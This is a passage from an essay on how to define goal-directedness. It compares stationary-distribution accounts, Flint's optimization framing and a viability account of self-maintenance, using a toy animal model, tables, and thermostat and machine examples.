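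*Conditioning the logistic branching process on non-extinction* (2013) applies this idea to populations that competition eventually drives to extinction. It distinguishes between populations that have survived until now and those that will survive indefinitely. The distinction makes no difference in the example above because both states are equally dangerous. But suppose an active animal has an even chance of dying at each step and a resting one is safe. Of the animals alive at any given step, 70 per cent are still active, but those that go on to survive for a very long time spend only about 54 per cent of that time active (0.35/(0.35 + 0.3) ≈ 0.54). Anyone who defines an animal by its distribution would have to choose between these figures.

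Quasi-stationary distributions also don't fit ageing well. An animal whose starting state is drawn from such a distribution has the same risk of dying at every later step, whereas many real animals face a growing risk as they get older. One also has to decide which states count as dead before calculating the distribution, so it can describe how a living animal behaves but can't define what it is for the animal to be alive.

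Flint's *The ground of optimization* proposes two changes for systems that run down, adding an external power source or setting a time limit T, and these offer another way to deal with death. For the animal, a power source would mean unlimited food, which would prevent starvation but not a fatal accident. A time limit works whatever the cause of death, but the results depend on T. The table shows how this animal divides its time, on average, over periods of different lengths.

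| Period | Alive at the end | Time active | Time resting | Time dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90.4% | 66.3% | 28.4% | 5.3% |
| 100 steps | 36.6% | 43.9% | 18.8% | 37.2% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 90.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Conditioning on survival removes the last column and gives 70/30 for every finite period. A time limit T gives nearly the same answer if it is much shorter than the expected lifetime, but the shares may not settle in so short a time. If the animal changed state as rarely as the slow on/off machine, about a third of the animals would die before the shares settled.

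Flint doesn't think eventual decay is a very serious objection, since it applies to every steady state in physics. People say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will eventually decay. Ignoring decay is reasonable when a system corrects itself much faster than it wears out, but it is less helpful for growth, which can take up much of an organism's life. Flint describes a growing tree as moving towards the set of configurations in which it is full-sized. This region goal describes the growth better than any invariant distribution would.

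### Keeping up the conditions for existence

Even if an organism did have a stable distribution, it might not be aiming at that distribution. Friston and Ao say that valuable states are just the ones an agent frequents. *On Bayesian Mechanics* is more cautious and describes the steady-state distribution as a set of preferences that a system "looks as if" it is trying to bring about. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls the free energy principle almost tautological and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, a general description that makes testable predictions only when applied to a particular kind of system.

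In their work on paths, Friston and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any behaviour and any preferences, there are prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. They add that we can't establish whether such a description is true of what happens inside the system, so we can't tell the loose wire from the correcting controller by this description alone.

*A Matter of Time* offers a rival account, in which being goal-directed means maintaining the conditions for one's own continued existence. It argues that steady-state descriptions are too permissive because they can fit pendulums, candles and power grids as well as organisms. Recovering from disturbances isn't enough either, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also do that.

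On this account, an organism differs from other systems because it keeps rebuilding the structures that keep it going. A cell's enzymes and membranes control its chemical reactions, and the cell uses those reactions to replace the enzymes and membranes as they wear out. If it stopped, it would fall apart. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, but doing so doesn't rebuild the thermostat. The paper uses the word "agency" only for systems that also anticipate what will happen and adjust how they interact with their surroundings accordingly.

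The two accounts agree about many ordinary cases. A healthy animal that holds its temperature near 37°C is both keeping a distribution and preserving itself, and neither task has a final state. The table shows how the accounts can disagree.

| Case | Does it keep its distribution? | Does it maintain the conditions for its own existence? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult animal with a steady routine | Yes | Yes |
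| Thermostat holding a room at 20°C | Yes | No |
| Animal that becomes nocturnal because food is available only at night | No | Yes |
| Animal with a normal temperature and routine whose tissues have stopped repairing themselves | Yes, for a while | No |

The third case suggests an experiment in which an animal's usual routine no longer gets it enough food. If the animal kept to its routine and starved, that would suggest it was keeping a distribution of activity. If it changed its routine to eat, its old distribution was only a means of staying alive. A defender of the distribution account could reply that the animal was keeping a distribution over its energy reserves instead, but would then have to explain why energy reserves matter more than hours of activity. The obvious explanation is that the animal needs energy to survive.

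The accounts also differ on rare states. An animal may spend only a few minutes of its life escaping from predators. If a state's value is measured by its frequency, escaping matters very little, but on the viability account it matters a great deal because the animal would otherwise be dead.

Pacific salmon are a difficult case for the viability account because they die after spawning, so the behaviour doesn't preserve the individual. *A Matter of Time* allows for this by counting activity that reproduces an organization as well as activity that maintains it, but then the lineage continues rather than the individual animal. The account also doesn't specify a particular pattern of behaviour, since an animal may survive on many different routines. The paper proposes experimental signs for telling its categories apart, but describes them as provisional.

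For a manufactured system, the viability account mainly determines whose goal it is. The factory machine may correct its share perfectly whenever a relay sticks, but its owner chose the 70 per cent target and a mechanic replaces its worn parts. On this account, the machine keeps a regime for its owner and has no goal of its own.
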